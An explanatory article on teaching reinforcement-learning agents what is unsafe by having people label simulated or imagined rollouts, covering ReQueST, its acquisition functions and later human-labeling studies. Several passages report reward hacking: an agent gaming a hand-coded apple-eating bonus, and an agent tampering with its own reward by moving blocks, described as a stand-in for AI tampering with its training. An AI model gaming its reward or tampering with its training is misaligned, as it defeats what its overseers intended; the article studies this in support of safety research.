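# Labeling simulated and imagined behavior instead of real unsafe behavior

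## What does it mean to label behavior that never happened?

Labeling imagined behavior is a way to teach a machine what counts as unsafe before it has done anything unsafe. A computer generates an example of behavior, such as a short video of a simulated car drifting toward the edge of a road, and people label it acceptable or dangerous. A neural network learns from these labels to judge situations that nobody has labeled, and the machine relies on that network once it begins to act in the world.

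Labeling simulated or imagined behavior addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts. The agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that must drive a car off a cliff to learn not to. Replacing the score with a human judge does not help much, because the judge can label the fall only after it happens. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) made this objection to earlier work on human feedback, in which people evaluated what an agent had already done. Its examples of things nobody wants an agent to try even once were driving a mobile robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss.

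### Human intervention during training

The most direct alternative is to have a person oversee the agent while it learns. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error*, using three Atari games in which they defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed an action that would cause a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the human's decisions, and it took over.

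In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned the game without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which could happen in more ways than the catastrophes in the other two games. Deaths there fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. With an earlier Blocker, after 16 million frames the agent found a corner at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognize the danger, and deaths climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them also failed, because the agent's network gradually lost what it had learned about catastrophes and the agent had to cause more of them to relearn it.

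Saunders and colleagues gave a formula for how much time the overseer must spend labeling. It multiplies the seconds needed to judge one observation by the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and by the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. For Pong the figures were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, or a little over four hours. The number of observations per catastrophe grows as the agent improves. Once the Pong agent had learned to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe roughly once every 100,000 observations. An overseer who started with an agent that careful would need 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges scattered through many rooms, the estimate was at least a year.

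Robotics still uses this arrangement. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as needing a skilled operator to monitor training continuously. On five manipulation tasks with a real robot arm, the human intervention rate averaged 54% under HIL-SERL, an established method in which an operator supplies the corrections, and 0.77% under the paper's own system, which learns when to hand control to automatic corrections. That removes most of the labor, but the arm still makes its mistakes in the real world, with human takeover as the last resort.

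Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent with a good model of its world might get around their formula by learning which actions are catastrophic without trying any, much as chemists know to avoid certain chemicals to which no human has ever been exposed. Given the formula, this is attractive because a researcher who has a computer generate the behavior can decide how many safe observations a person sees for each dangerous one, however careful the agent has become.

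### The vocabulary, with a car

Suppose a car has to learn to stay on a road. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses steering, throttle and brake. Letting the policy drive for a while produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states (the car's position, its speed, the camera image) and the actions taken in them. A rollout on a real road is a real execution and can cause damage. An imagined rollout has the same form, but a computer generates it without moving the car. An unsafe state is one that the people responsible for the car want it never to enter, such as being on the grass. A hazard is a way the actual environment can lead to an unsafe state, such as a wet bend that carries the car onto the grass.

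A world model is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows from a given state and action. For example, it can predict the next camera image from a car's speed and how far the wheel is turned. A reward model is a network trained on human feedback to predict how good a state or action is. A cost model also learns from human feedback, but it predicts only whether, or how badly, a state or action is unsafe. A world model can accurately predict the car's path onto the grass without containing any information about whether driving on grass is bad. That information has to come from people, through the reward or cost model.

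The car is also a standard test case. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) both used the video game Car Racing, in which the agent should cover as much track as it can and keep off the grass. In both, the game stands in for the real environment, and a world model trained on recordings of the game generates the imagined rollouts.

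People can express their judgment of a rollout in several forms:

- Category labels sort each step into a class; Reddy and colleagues used good, unsafe and neutral.
- Pairwise preferences record which of two clips a person finds better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this form is now so common that the name of the whole field often stands for it alone.
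- Reward curves are lines that a person draws along a video with the mouse, higher where things go better. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, found that one person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

Cabi and colleagues found that people agreed well on which moments in a video were better but not on the overall scale of the curves they drew, so they trained their network on the ordering and ignored the heights. They also warned that curves suit some tasks badly, including those where variable speed is important. Curves may therefore be a poor fit for driving.

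### The pipeline

Put together, the method runs through seven steps.

1. Collect experience in the actual environment.
2. Write a simulator, or train a world model on the recordings.
3. Generate imagined rollouts.
4. Have people label them.
5. Train a reward model or a cost model on the labels.
6. Train a policy inside the simulator or world model, or set up a planner that uses it.
7. Deploy the agent in the actual environment.

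Only collection and deployment take place in the actual environment. Generating, labeling and training happen in between and can repeat several times, until a person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.

The safety of data collection depends on the people who do it. Rahtz and colleagues asked paid contractors to explore a three-dimensional game world thoroughly while avoiding its dangers, and the contractors' mistakes were the only safety violations during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that the recordings should also include past or staged failures, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones, because the world model must be trained on examples from enough of the environment to predict it well. On this view, people label behavior that never happened, but something similar may have had to happen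 first to train the world model.

The world model in that work can produce driving that nobody did. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers. A second network combines this list with the car's action and a running memory of what went before, and outputs a probability distribution over the next list. The program draws one sample from the distribution, and a decoder turns it back into an image. The program then feeds the sample back in with another action, and repeats the process to generate frame after frame. The actions can be random, but Kazantzidis and colleagues had a person drive inside the world model with the arrow keys and deliberately visit unsafe states. ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, instead has an optimizer search for the rollouts most worth labeling.

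How labels are used to train a model depends on their form. With pairwise preferences, the reward model scores every step of both clips and adds up the scores for each clip. If the totals are A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e^A / (e^A + e^B), so totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the choices people made. Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask whether each clip is safe, and they give more weight to preferences based on safety than to those based on, say, covering more track.

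Training a cost model from labels on whole segments requires working out which states were unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask the labeler to call a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. A segment that ends with the car on the grass is therefore labeled unsafe even though most of the driving was sound. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe gives the probability that the whole segment is safe, but this product approaches zero over a long segment: 500 steps, each 99% likely to be safe, come out below 1%. The paper's method instead gives every state its segment's label and trains a classifier on the resulting noisy data. This works because safe states appear in both kinds of segment, while unsafe states appear only in unsafe ones. The classifier treats a state as unsafe if it occurs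 more often in segments labeled unsafe than in segments labeled safe.

This procedure may classify some safe states as unsafe, but it will not classify an unsafe state as safe, so a policy that satisfies the learned cost also satisfies the true one. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that every state appears in the labeled data. The second assumption is hard to meet with imagined rollouts, because labelers can't see a hazard that the simulator or world model never produces.

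At deployment, the agent commonly uses model predictive control, in which it simulates many action sequences, executes the start of the best one, then plans again. The agent of Rahtz and colleagues simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 actions of the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeated the process. Such an agent still needs supervision even if it has performed well inside the model. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of world models for robots, recommends keeping human supervision and an emergency stop for physical trials, because imperfect predictions and rewards can lead to unsafe actions.

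### Three sources of imagined rollouts

In a hand-written simulator, engineers program the physics themselves. They need equations, geometric models of the objects, and values for quantities such as mass and friction that are often hard to measure. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list common errors in how these simulators model surfaces gripping and slipping, parts bending and wearing out, and battery voltage dropping under load. Simulated people usually follow predefined motion patterns and react to the robot in basic ways, which may not matter for a car on an empty track but does near a school. An agent can also score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, which is one way the reality gap, the difference between predicted and actual events, becomes dangerous.

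A world model learned from recordings needs no equations, but the recordings must be varied enough. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a physics simulator may state the conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalizes from them. An engineer can look up the speed at which a tire formula stops holding, but not the corresponding limit for a network. The compression that makes a world model fast can also remove details that matter, such as a small obstacle far down the road.

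The third source is a general generative model, trained on a large and varied collection of video or text and then adapted to the task. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, because it says models trained only on a company's own driving learn from limited experience. The simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars never observed, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a truck facing the wrong way, in both camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). Waymo built it to prepare its driving software, but labelers could also judge clips of this kind. Such models need to be adapted to the agent's own sensors and controls, and Wang and colleagues caution that realistic images can conceal errors of cause and physics. A convincing video of a car in flood water, for example, is poor evidence of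 how that car would brake. For an agent that works through text, a language model can write the reply that a computer or a correspondent might send back, but even a fluent reply may differ from the one the agent would have received.

### When nobody can write the rule

Training agents in simulation is routine, and most of it involves no human labels because someone has programmed the safety rule. For example, a program might check whether a vehicle's wheels have left the track and subtract points if they have. In the standard formal setting, the constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its total cost below a set limit. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) points out that this setting supplies the cost function by definition. Replacing a hand-written simulator with a learned one need not change that. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*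 (2026) describes a system that plans and learns inside imagined rollouts with a safety cost as an explicit constraint, so people don't have to label the imagined behavior.

A programmed rule is fine for grass, but other faults quickly get harder to define. Chirra and colleagues give the examples of aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, which are hard to reduce to a formula because the verdict depends on every other car and pedestrian in the scene and partly on the judge's taste. Rules that look simple can fail too. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated success check that passes a part for reaching the right depth in its socket even when the part would not hold in a real fixture. Such a check could train the wrong behavior even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

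However, learning the rule from people does not by itself prevent accidents. Chirra and colleagues learn their cost model from feedback on rollouts that the current policy has already executed. They worked in simulated benchmarks, where a crash harms no one. On a public road, the same procedure would label the overtake only after the car had made it.

Labeling imagined behavior is useful when the behavior is too dangerous to carry out and a rule defining what is unsafe is too hard to program. Instead of using such a rule, the method relies on the assumption, stated by Rahtz and colleagues, that a human can recognize when a rollout contains an unsafe state or is heading toward one.

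## How does a system choose which imagined behavior to show people?

A person can recognize an unsafe rollout only if the system shows them one. A world model given random steering can generate endless clips, but many of them look alike, and a reward model learns almost nothing from the five-hundredth clip of a car moving slowly along an empty road. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which clips to show.

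Much of the later work on this choice builds on ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization, which Reddy and colleagues published at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. A query is one item that a labeler has to judge, and a trajectory is a rollout. "Synthesis" means that ReQueST constructs each query from scratch, instead of picking it from a stock of recordings, to make the label as informative as possible.

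### The parts of ReQueST

Before anyone labels anything, ReQueST needs a model that generates starting states and a world model that predicts what follows from them. Leike and Reddy mention random trajectories and safe expert demonstrations as possible training data. Together, the two models assign a probability to every rollout τ:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

In this product, s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the action there, s₁ is the next state, and so on to the end of the clip. The probability is high when the car starts somewhere a car could start and each state follows plausibly from the one before. The product has no factor for how likely each action is, so swerving onto the grass at full throttle counts as no less probable than careful driving, as long as the car moves realistically. With such a factor, the search would tend to avoid accidents.

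The reward model is a classifier. For every step, it takes the state, the action and the next state, and outputs the probabilities that the step is good, unsafe or neutral. In Car Racing, a step is good if the car reaches a new patch of road, unsafe if the car is on the grass, and neutral if it stays on road it has already covered. Each class has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward for the step is the average of the three, weighted by their probabilities. Kazantzidis and colleagues, who rebuilt ReQueST to compare it with their own method, used 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A step with a 20% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The designer chooses the reward for each class, so the labels alone don't determine how much danger is worth accepting. With these values, an agent gains reward overall by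 crossing nine steps of grass to reach one new patch of road.

ReQueST trains several of these classifiers, called an ensemble, on the same labels and averages their outputs. Each classifier starts from different random weights. After training, they give similar outputs for states that resemble the labeled ones but often disagree about other states, so their disagreement roughly indicates which states the labels don't yet cover.

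### The search for a query

To construct a query, ReQueST looks for the rollout that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The acquisition function J scores how useful a label on this rollout would be. The logarithm of p(τ) drops when the rollout departs from what the world model predicts, so it penalizes a car that jumps sideways or a road that dissolves. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much realism counts relative to usefulness. Suppose a sideways jump lowers log p(τ) by 100. With λ at 0.1, the rollout with the jump needs a J more than 10 points higher to beat the same rollout without it.

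The search uses gradients. The world model and the classifiers are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a tiny change in each action or state would alter the total. It adjusts all of them slightly to raise the total, then repeats. These adjustments can turn a clip of aimless driving into one in which the car drives off the road.

A simpler approach is to generate many candidates and keep the best, but this limits the choice to the candidates generated. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) compared the approaches by tuning a controller that keeps a unicycle robot on a set path. Synthesized queries gave the best tracking in every experiment. Choosing among sampled candidates sometimes came close, but it took more computation because the program had to score each candidate. Queries synthesized at random did worst.

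### Four acquisition functions

ReQueST runs its search with four versions of J. One of them looks for disagreement within the ensemble:

J(τ) = sum over steps of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here m is the number of classifiers, pᵢ is the set of class probabilities from classifier i, and p̄ is the ensemble's average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. Suppose an ensemble has two classifiers, leaving out the class good for simplicity. If one puts the chance that a step is unsafe at 90% and the other at 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is about 0.37. If both put it at 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. Classifiers that contradict each other need more labels. When both settle on 50%, another label would not resolve much, because they may have learned from labels that were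 themselves divided, for instance on a car with one wheel over the kerb. In Car Racing, this search produced a car that drives to the edge of the road and slows down.

Another version of J is simply the predicted reward, added up over the clip:

J(τ) = sum over steps of r̂(s, a, s′)

The planner will maximize the same quantity after deployment, so the clip previews what the agent would try to do with the current reward model. A sound model produces ordinary driving, such as following the road and taking a turn. If the model is wrong somewhere, the search tends to find the mistake. Suppose the early labeled examples happened to show new patches of road only beside the kerb, and the classifiers came to treat the kerb itself as good. The clip would show a car staying close to the kerb for no reason, the labeler would mark those steps neutral or unsafe, and the next round of training would correct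 the error. Collecting reward through such an error is called reward hacking, and this query lets the labeler catch it in a video before the agent acts on it.

With the sign reversed, the system searches for the lowest predicted reward, and the resulting clip shows the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. Unlike the overseer in the work of Saunders and colleagues, the labeler does not have to wait for a careful agent to make a mistake. However, the search targets states that the reward model already scores badly, so if the classifiers all mistake a pothole for ordinary road, the search won't target it.

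The remaining acquisition function ignores reward and looks for novelty:

J(τ) = −(1/|D|) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′))

D is the set of rollouts that already have labels, |D| is their number, the sum runs over every τ′ in D, and d is the distance between two rollouts, measured state by state. An exact copy of a labeled clip adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, while a clip at distance 3 adds 0.05, so the score rises as the new clip moves away from everything in D. Disagreement can't expose a mistake that all the classifiers share, but novelty sometimes can, because it doesn't depend on their predictions. Novelty can also waste a query. When Reddy and colleagues required realism, the most novel clip in Car Racing was a car standing still.

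### One round of labeling

At the start, the set of labels is empty and the classifiers are untrained. ReQueST runs the search once for each of the four acquisition functions, and a decoder turns the four resulting rollouts into video. The labeler marks every step of each clip good, unsafe or neutral. The program adds these labels to the set, retrains the ensemble on the whole set and searches again.

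In the first round, the searches for high and low reward are close to arbitrary, because untrained classifiers have no basis for their predictions. Once people have labeled a few clips of grass, the low-reward search finds more grass, from other angles and at other speeds. The high-reward search finds behavior that the classifiers have wrongly classified as progress. No agent acts in the real environment until the loop ends.

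The searches take longer than the labeling. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that computing one 50-step Car Racing clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds, while a person took an average of 1.66 seconds to label each step. At those rates, a round of four clips takes about 13 minutes to compute and under six minutes to label.

### Results on two tasks

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines adapted from earlier work, both of which collected labels on real rollouts in the training environment. The agent moved at random in one baseline and pursued the highest reward the current model predicted in the other.

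Their simpler task was two-dimensional navigation. A point moves across a square and has to reach a goal region near the lower left corner without entering a trap near the upper right. It starts at the lower left corner during training but at the upper right in the test, where the trap is in its way. ReQueST classified all the unsafe states correctly, while the baselines detected none of them. Leike and Reddy's charts of the test show the baseline agents never reaching the goal and crashing in 70% to 90% of runs.

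Leike and Reddy attribute the baselines' failure to the agent's starting point. An agent that begins at the lower left finds the goal immediately and stops exploring, so it is unlikely to produce a rollout near the trap for anyone to label. With so little to learn from, the baselines' reward models also extended the goal region far beyond its true boundary, which left them open to reward hacking. In the same charts, the ReQueST agent's crash rate starts at about 90% and falls to zero as labels accumulate. Its success rate stays between 60% and 80%, so in a fair share of the runs the agent avoided the trap but did not reach the goal.

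In Car Racing, where each state is an image, the ReQueST agent reached a total reward of nearly 1,700, while both baselines stayed below 1,000. When Reddy and colleagues removed the acquisition functions one at a time, dropping the lowest-reward queries hurt performance most in this task. This may be because the labeler then sees little of what lies beyond the road's edge. When the searches have to be realistic, the high-reward clip stays on the road, the novel clip shows a stationary car, and the disagreement clip goes only as far as the edge. Leike and Reddy report that the value of each kind of query depended on the task and on the amount of data already collected.

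### How much the comparison was worth

A synthetic oracle, rather than a person, supplied every label in these experiments, according to the notes to the researchers' published code, *ReQueST*. For Car Racing, the oracle could not use the game's own score, because an imagined frame has no corresponding position in the game. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the oracle was instead another reward model, trained on many expert and random recordings. Unlike a person, such a model applies the same standard to every frame, without fatigue or hesitation over blurred images. The experiments therefore tested whether the search finds informative queries, but not how reliably people could label them. Rahtz and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues later ran the method with human labelers.

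The navigation result is weaker than it sounds. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics for that task by hand, so the experiment did not involve the errors of a learned world model. The queries were also only one step long, with λ set to zero so that realism did not count. The search could therefore place the point anywhere in the square, including inside the trap, and get a label for that location. With enough such queries, a method would be unlikely to miss a trap in a two-dimensional square. The baselines could get labels only for places they reached, and the task's layout gave them little chance of reaching the trap. The experiment shows that labels on imagined states can teach a network about a region the agent has never visited, but it is much weaker evidence on whether ReQueST would find a hazard in a space too large to cover.

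Car Racing is the better evidence because its world model was learned and worked from images. Even there, ReQueST's advantage depended on the starting states differing between training and test. When Reddy and colleagues made them the same, ReQueST did no better than real rollouts and sometimes did worse. This is to be expected, because if the agent will meet the same situations after deployment as in training, its own rollouts already sample them well, and time spent labeling states it will rarely reach is partly wasted.

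Equal performance would still be a good result for safety, because the baselines visit unsafe states to get labels on them and ReQueST does not. But that advantage depends on how the world model's training data was collected. Rahtz and colleagues point out that the original work trained its dynamics models on random exploration, which may itself be unsafe. A robot that moves randomly around a workshop to gather training data may simply have its accidents at that earlier stage. The case for ReQueST is strongest when safe or already existing recordings are enough to train the world model and the deployed agent will face situations that its training runs would not have reached.

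### Realistic or informative queries

The value of λ determines how far a query may depart from what could really happen. At zero, the search optimizes J without constraint and can combine states that never follow one another. As λ grows, the rollout must stay closer to the world model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues also used a hard constraint, written λ = ∞, under which every state must be the one the world model predicts, and the search can influence it only through the actions.

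On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show realistic and informative clips from Car Racing. Most of the informative clips resemble the realistic ones but go further toward their target and look less natural. The exception is the search for novelty, where the car stands still in the realistic version but heads for the edge of the map in the informative one, where the scenery gives way to a white void. That behavior is novel, but the reward model would learn little about driving from a label on it, and a person might not know what label to give.

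No single value of λ was best across tasks. In the main experiments, Reddy and colleagues used the two extremes, λ = 0 for navigation and λ = ∞ for Car Racing, probably because what makes a state "unrealistic" differs between the tasks. In navigation, a state is a pair of coordinates. The point may not be able to jump from one corner to another in a single step, but both corners are real locations, and whether a location lies in the trap doesn't depend on how the point got there. The label is therefore correct and useful even if the movement was impossible. In Car Racing, the search works on a compressed list of numbers that represents an image, and most such lists don't correspond to any scene in the game. If the search changes the numbers freely, the decoder may produce a blur. Labeling it would train the classifiers on an input they will never receive again, so the search that found it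 would be wasted.

Work at the unrealistic end of the scale fits this explanation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses no world model. Two language models first jointly select a few measurable features of a task, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown, along with a likely range for each. An imagined trajectory is a set of totals, one for each feature, drawn at random from those ranges. The program finds the pair of trajectories on which the reward functions still compatible with earlier answers disagree most, and presents it for a preference judgment. It considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, which the researchers hope will make them easier to compare. The method doesn't guarantee that a combination of totals could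 occur, so a query can include a severe lockdown with soaring infections and empty hospitals.

On pandemic, insulin and highway simulators, EARS needed no more preferences than methods that learned from real trajectories, and often fewer. But the results were substantially worse when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead of the chosen features. Implausible combinations of numbers seem to do little harm when each number has its own meaning, as a coordinate does.

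The comparison with real trajectories favors EARS in one respect, because the researchers fitted its simulated labeler to the true ranking of the same 500 real trajectories that they used to score the result. They needed a substitute for the true reward function because the labeler had to judge feature totals, which the true function does not accept as input. In other experiments, a language model supplied the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about trajectories that could not physically happen.

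### Cheaper queries and better targets

Later researchers also asked people about imagined rollouts but changed how they found the rollouts. Rahtz and colleagues used two of the four acquisition functions. They began with 500 clips from random actions, trained a reward model on the labels, then optimized 200 more clips for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

Kazantzidis and colleagues object mainly to how long ReQueST keeps the labeler waiting. The best ReQueST model in their tests needed 75 clips, which took the computer 242 minutes to generate. In their own approach, a person steers the agent inside the world model, and the program cuts clips at random from the recorded runs. This needed only ten runs of about 30 seconds. On a measure of how much the states within a clip vary, the human-driven clips averaged 25.64 and ReQueST's optimized clips 14.38. With the same kind of labels in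 both cases, agents trained on the human-driven clips earned a higher total reward, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), and the time spent on grass did not differ.

A few kinds of state appeared only in the optimized clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute these to rare situations that the agent does not need to prioritize. That may be right for total reward, but it is a risky assumption for safety, because a rare situation can cause an accident. A person driving through the world model will visit the dangers they think of, while an optimizer has at least some chance of finding others. Kazantzidis and colleagues also suggest having a person drive first and then running one or a few rounds of optimization to fill the gaps, which seems more sensible when there is enough computing time.

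In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) build queries from the trajectories a planner generates. The planner draws a batch of action sequences, simulates them in the world model, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, draws a new batch similar to those, and repeats. The behavior is poor in early batches and improves in later ones. Liu and colleagues save some trajectories from every stage, because using only the final batch would make people choose between near-copies. From the saved trajectories, they select the pairs for which a person's answer should reveal the most about that person's reward function.

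Liu and colleagues say such queries take no extra computation because they are a by-product of planning, while Kazantzidis and colleagues say the planning itself takes significant computation. Both can be true, because Liu and colleagues' agent acts in the real environment while it learns and has to plan anyway. A system that must not act until the labeling is over has no such planning to reuse. Liu and colleagues also criticize ReQueST for requiring a label on every state, whereas their method needs only one preference for each pair of trajectories.

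There is also an argument against selecting queries by disagreement at all. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the queries with the greatest ensemble disagreement often lie outside the states that the current policy visits. People then label behavior that has little to do with what the agent is learning. This is consistent with ReQueST gaining nothing when training and test started from the same states. But the trap in the navigation task also lay outside the policy's usual path, so queries limited to states on that path would have missed it. How many queries should cover states off the path depends on how likely the deployed agent is to leave it and how bad the consequences would be. ReQueST does not account for either factor and gives each acquisition function one query per round.

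All of these methods look for behavior within a given environment. *CRED* (2026) also varies the environment, because the surroundings determine which trajectories are possible and which of a person's preferences can show up in them. For example, people can't reveal whether they prefer a short icy road or a long dry one on a map that has only dry roads. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), explains that the method finds trajectories to compare by drawing several candidate reward functions from its current estimate and training a policy for each as if that candidate were the true one. In a grid world and in navigation on street maps, the method learned people's reward functions in fewer rounds than earlier methods, and the results carried over better to new environments. The main drawback is again computing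 time, because every candidate reward function needs its own policy.

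## Has it worked with labels from real people?

In the original ReQueST experiments, Reddy and colleagues had a program label every clip. Two teams have since used labels from people. Rahtz and colleagues applied ReQueST to a three-dimensional game in 2022, and Kazantzidis and colleagues published a method in July 2026 in which a person drives inside the world model and then compares clips. Both studies used a video game as the real environment. In both, the agents learned to avoid dangers they had met only in imagination. In Car Racing and one version of the three-dimensional game, they did their tasks less well than agents that learned by acting, but in the other version they did better.

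### Apples, cliffs and blocks

In Rahtz and colleagues' game, the agent moves around an arena with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees 96-by-72-pixel color images from its own position and can move forward, move backward and turn. It eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, about 15 seconds, and ends early if the agent eats the apple behind the gate.

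In one version of the game, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. The other version has two red blocks, and the distance between them sets the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives, so the agent can change its own reward by bumping into a block. The researchers counted any contact with a block as unsafe, as a simple stand-in for an AI system that tampers with its own training. Each version has three arena sizes. The apples are equally far from the agent in all three, so a larger arena leaves more room to avoid the edge or the blocks.

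Twenty contractors each spent eight hours recording runs for the world model, about 15,000 in total. They were told to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles and vary how they moved, without falling off or touching a block. Eating apples was only a small part of the job, because the world model would have learned little about the rest of the arena from recordings of efficient apple-collecting.

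Labeling took far less time. A single contractor spent eight hours drawing reward curves for 500 imagined clips of up to 50 steps, and the second round, with 200 clips, took two hours. According to the instructions, the curve should be at 0 when no apple is in view, at 2.5 when an apple is far away, and rise to 10 as the agent gets very close. It should drop to −10 as soon as the agent comes too near the edge or a block, even if there is an apple right beside it. The instructions allowed no values between 0 and −10. Because the curve drops before the agent falls, the reward model also learned to give low rewards for approaching the edge.

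The clips in the first round came from random actions. Half of those in the second, final round came from searches for the highest predicted reward and half from searches for the lowest. When the researchers retrained the reward model on fewer of the curves, the agent's performance leveled off after about 250 curves, so more labeling of the same kind would probably have helped little. About 94% of the human time in the project went into exploring the arena.

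The agent chose its actions by model predictive control, and every sequence it imagined was a turn of random length followed by a straight run. Even with 50 machines sharing the work, a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, which is much too slow for a robot among moving people.

The human labels defined only part of the task. The curves reward being near an apple, so an agent that maximized them would walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore programmed a bonus of 100 points for eating. The program could not observe eating directly, so it gave the bonus whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 (on a scale where the top of the curve is 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple suddenly vanishes. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. Learning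 from people is supposed to avoid this kind of loophole, which came from the only part of the reward written by hand.

### What the apple experiments found

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained R2D2, an established algorithm that learns by acting and has no world model. It received one point from the game for each apple and lost one for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. With penalties of five or ten points per fall, training failed to converge.

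Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors. The deployed agent made few safety errors and ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes, so the arena was not safe by default. Rahtz and colleagues attribute the uneaten apple mostly to the world model, whose blurry predictions made apples appear and disappear, causing the predicted reward to fluctuate.

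In the arenas with blocks, the ordinary agent hardly did the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high level until the end of the episode and hid any reward from apples. Only the ReQueST agent collected apples competently. It touched the blocks more often than the ReQueST agent in the arenas with an edge fell off, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the blocks being hard to avoid in the smaller arenas. The comparison with the ordinary agent is somewhat uneven, because the ReQueST agent's reward came from a network trained on human curves. The blocks had no effect on that network, so the agent gained nothing by moving them. Some of its advantage would therefore have remained even if nobody had labeled contact with a block as unsafe.

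The researchers also tried the simpler labels from the original work: good when the agent eats an apple, unsafe when it is near an edge or a block, and neutral otherwise. With these labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The actions in the first 500 clips were random, and only about 10 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had about 10 examples to learn the task from. A curve gives information about many more clips, because it rises whenever the agent moves toward an apple, even if the agent never reaches it. Eating also can't be seen in a single image, because the apple disappears between one frame and the next, so the researchers had to give the network five frames at a time for it to have any chance of recognizing eating.

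Rahtz and colleagues suspected a further problem in the second round. The predicted reward might stay flat until the moment an apple disappears, so small changes to the actions would not affect it and nothing would guide the search. They could not test this because their reward models trained on category labels were too poor. In Car Racing the same three categories work tolerably, probably because "good" means reaching a new patch of road, which happens constantly while the car is moving. Category labels are a poor choice when the event that matters is rare, including when that event is an accident.

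The reduction of 3 to 20 times is relative to an agent with no protection. The study does not include a comparison with an agent under human supervision, like the one that learned Pong without a catastrophe while a person blocked its mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues say that a comparison with a learned safety constraint would be valuable. They also worry about the people doing the work, because exploring the arena is extremely monotonous and contractors reported mild motion sickness from interface delays during one round of feedback.

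### Preferences from a program

Choosing the better of two clips is simpler than drawing a curve. In 2023, Liu and colleagues applied pairwise preferences to imagined rollouts with a method called MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), but every preference came from an error-free program rather than a person. To imitate the difficulty people have with close comparisons, the program skipped pairs whose true rewards were almost equal. The results therefore concern how much real experience a world model can save, and the study did not test human judgment.

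The agent first explores the real environment to collect recordings for the world model. It then plans with the world model and acts in the real environment, while the labeler compares trajectories the planner imagined. A few demonstrations can speed this up. The researchers train a network to copy the demonstrations, then run it inside the world model with different amounts of random action mixed in. They assume that runs with more random action are worse, which gives the reward model ranked pairs before the labeler has compared any trajectories.

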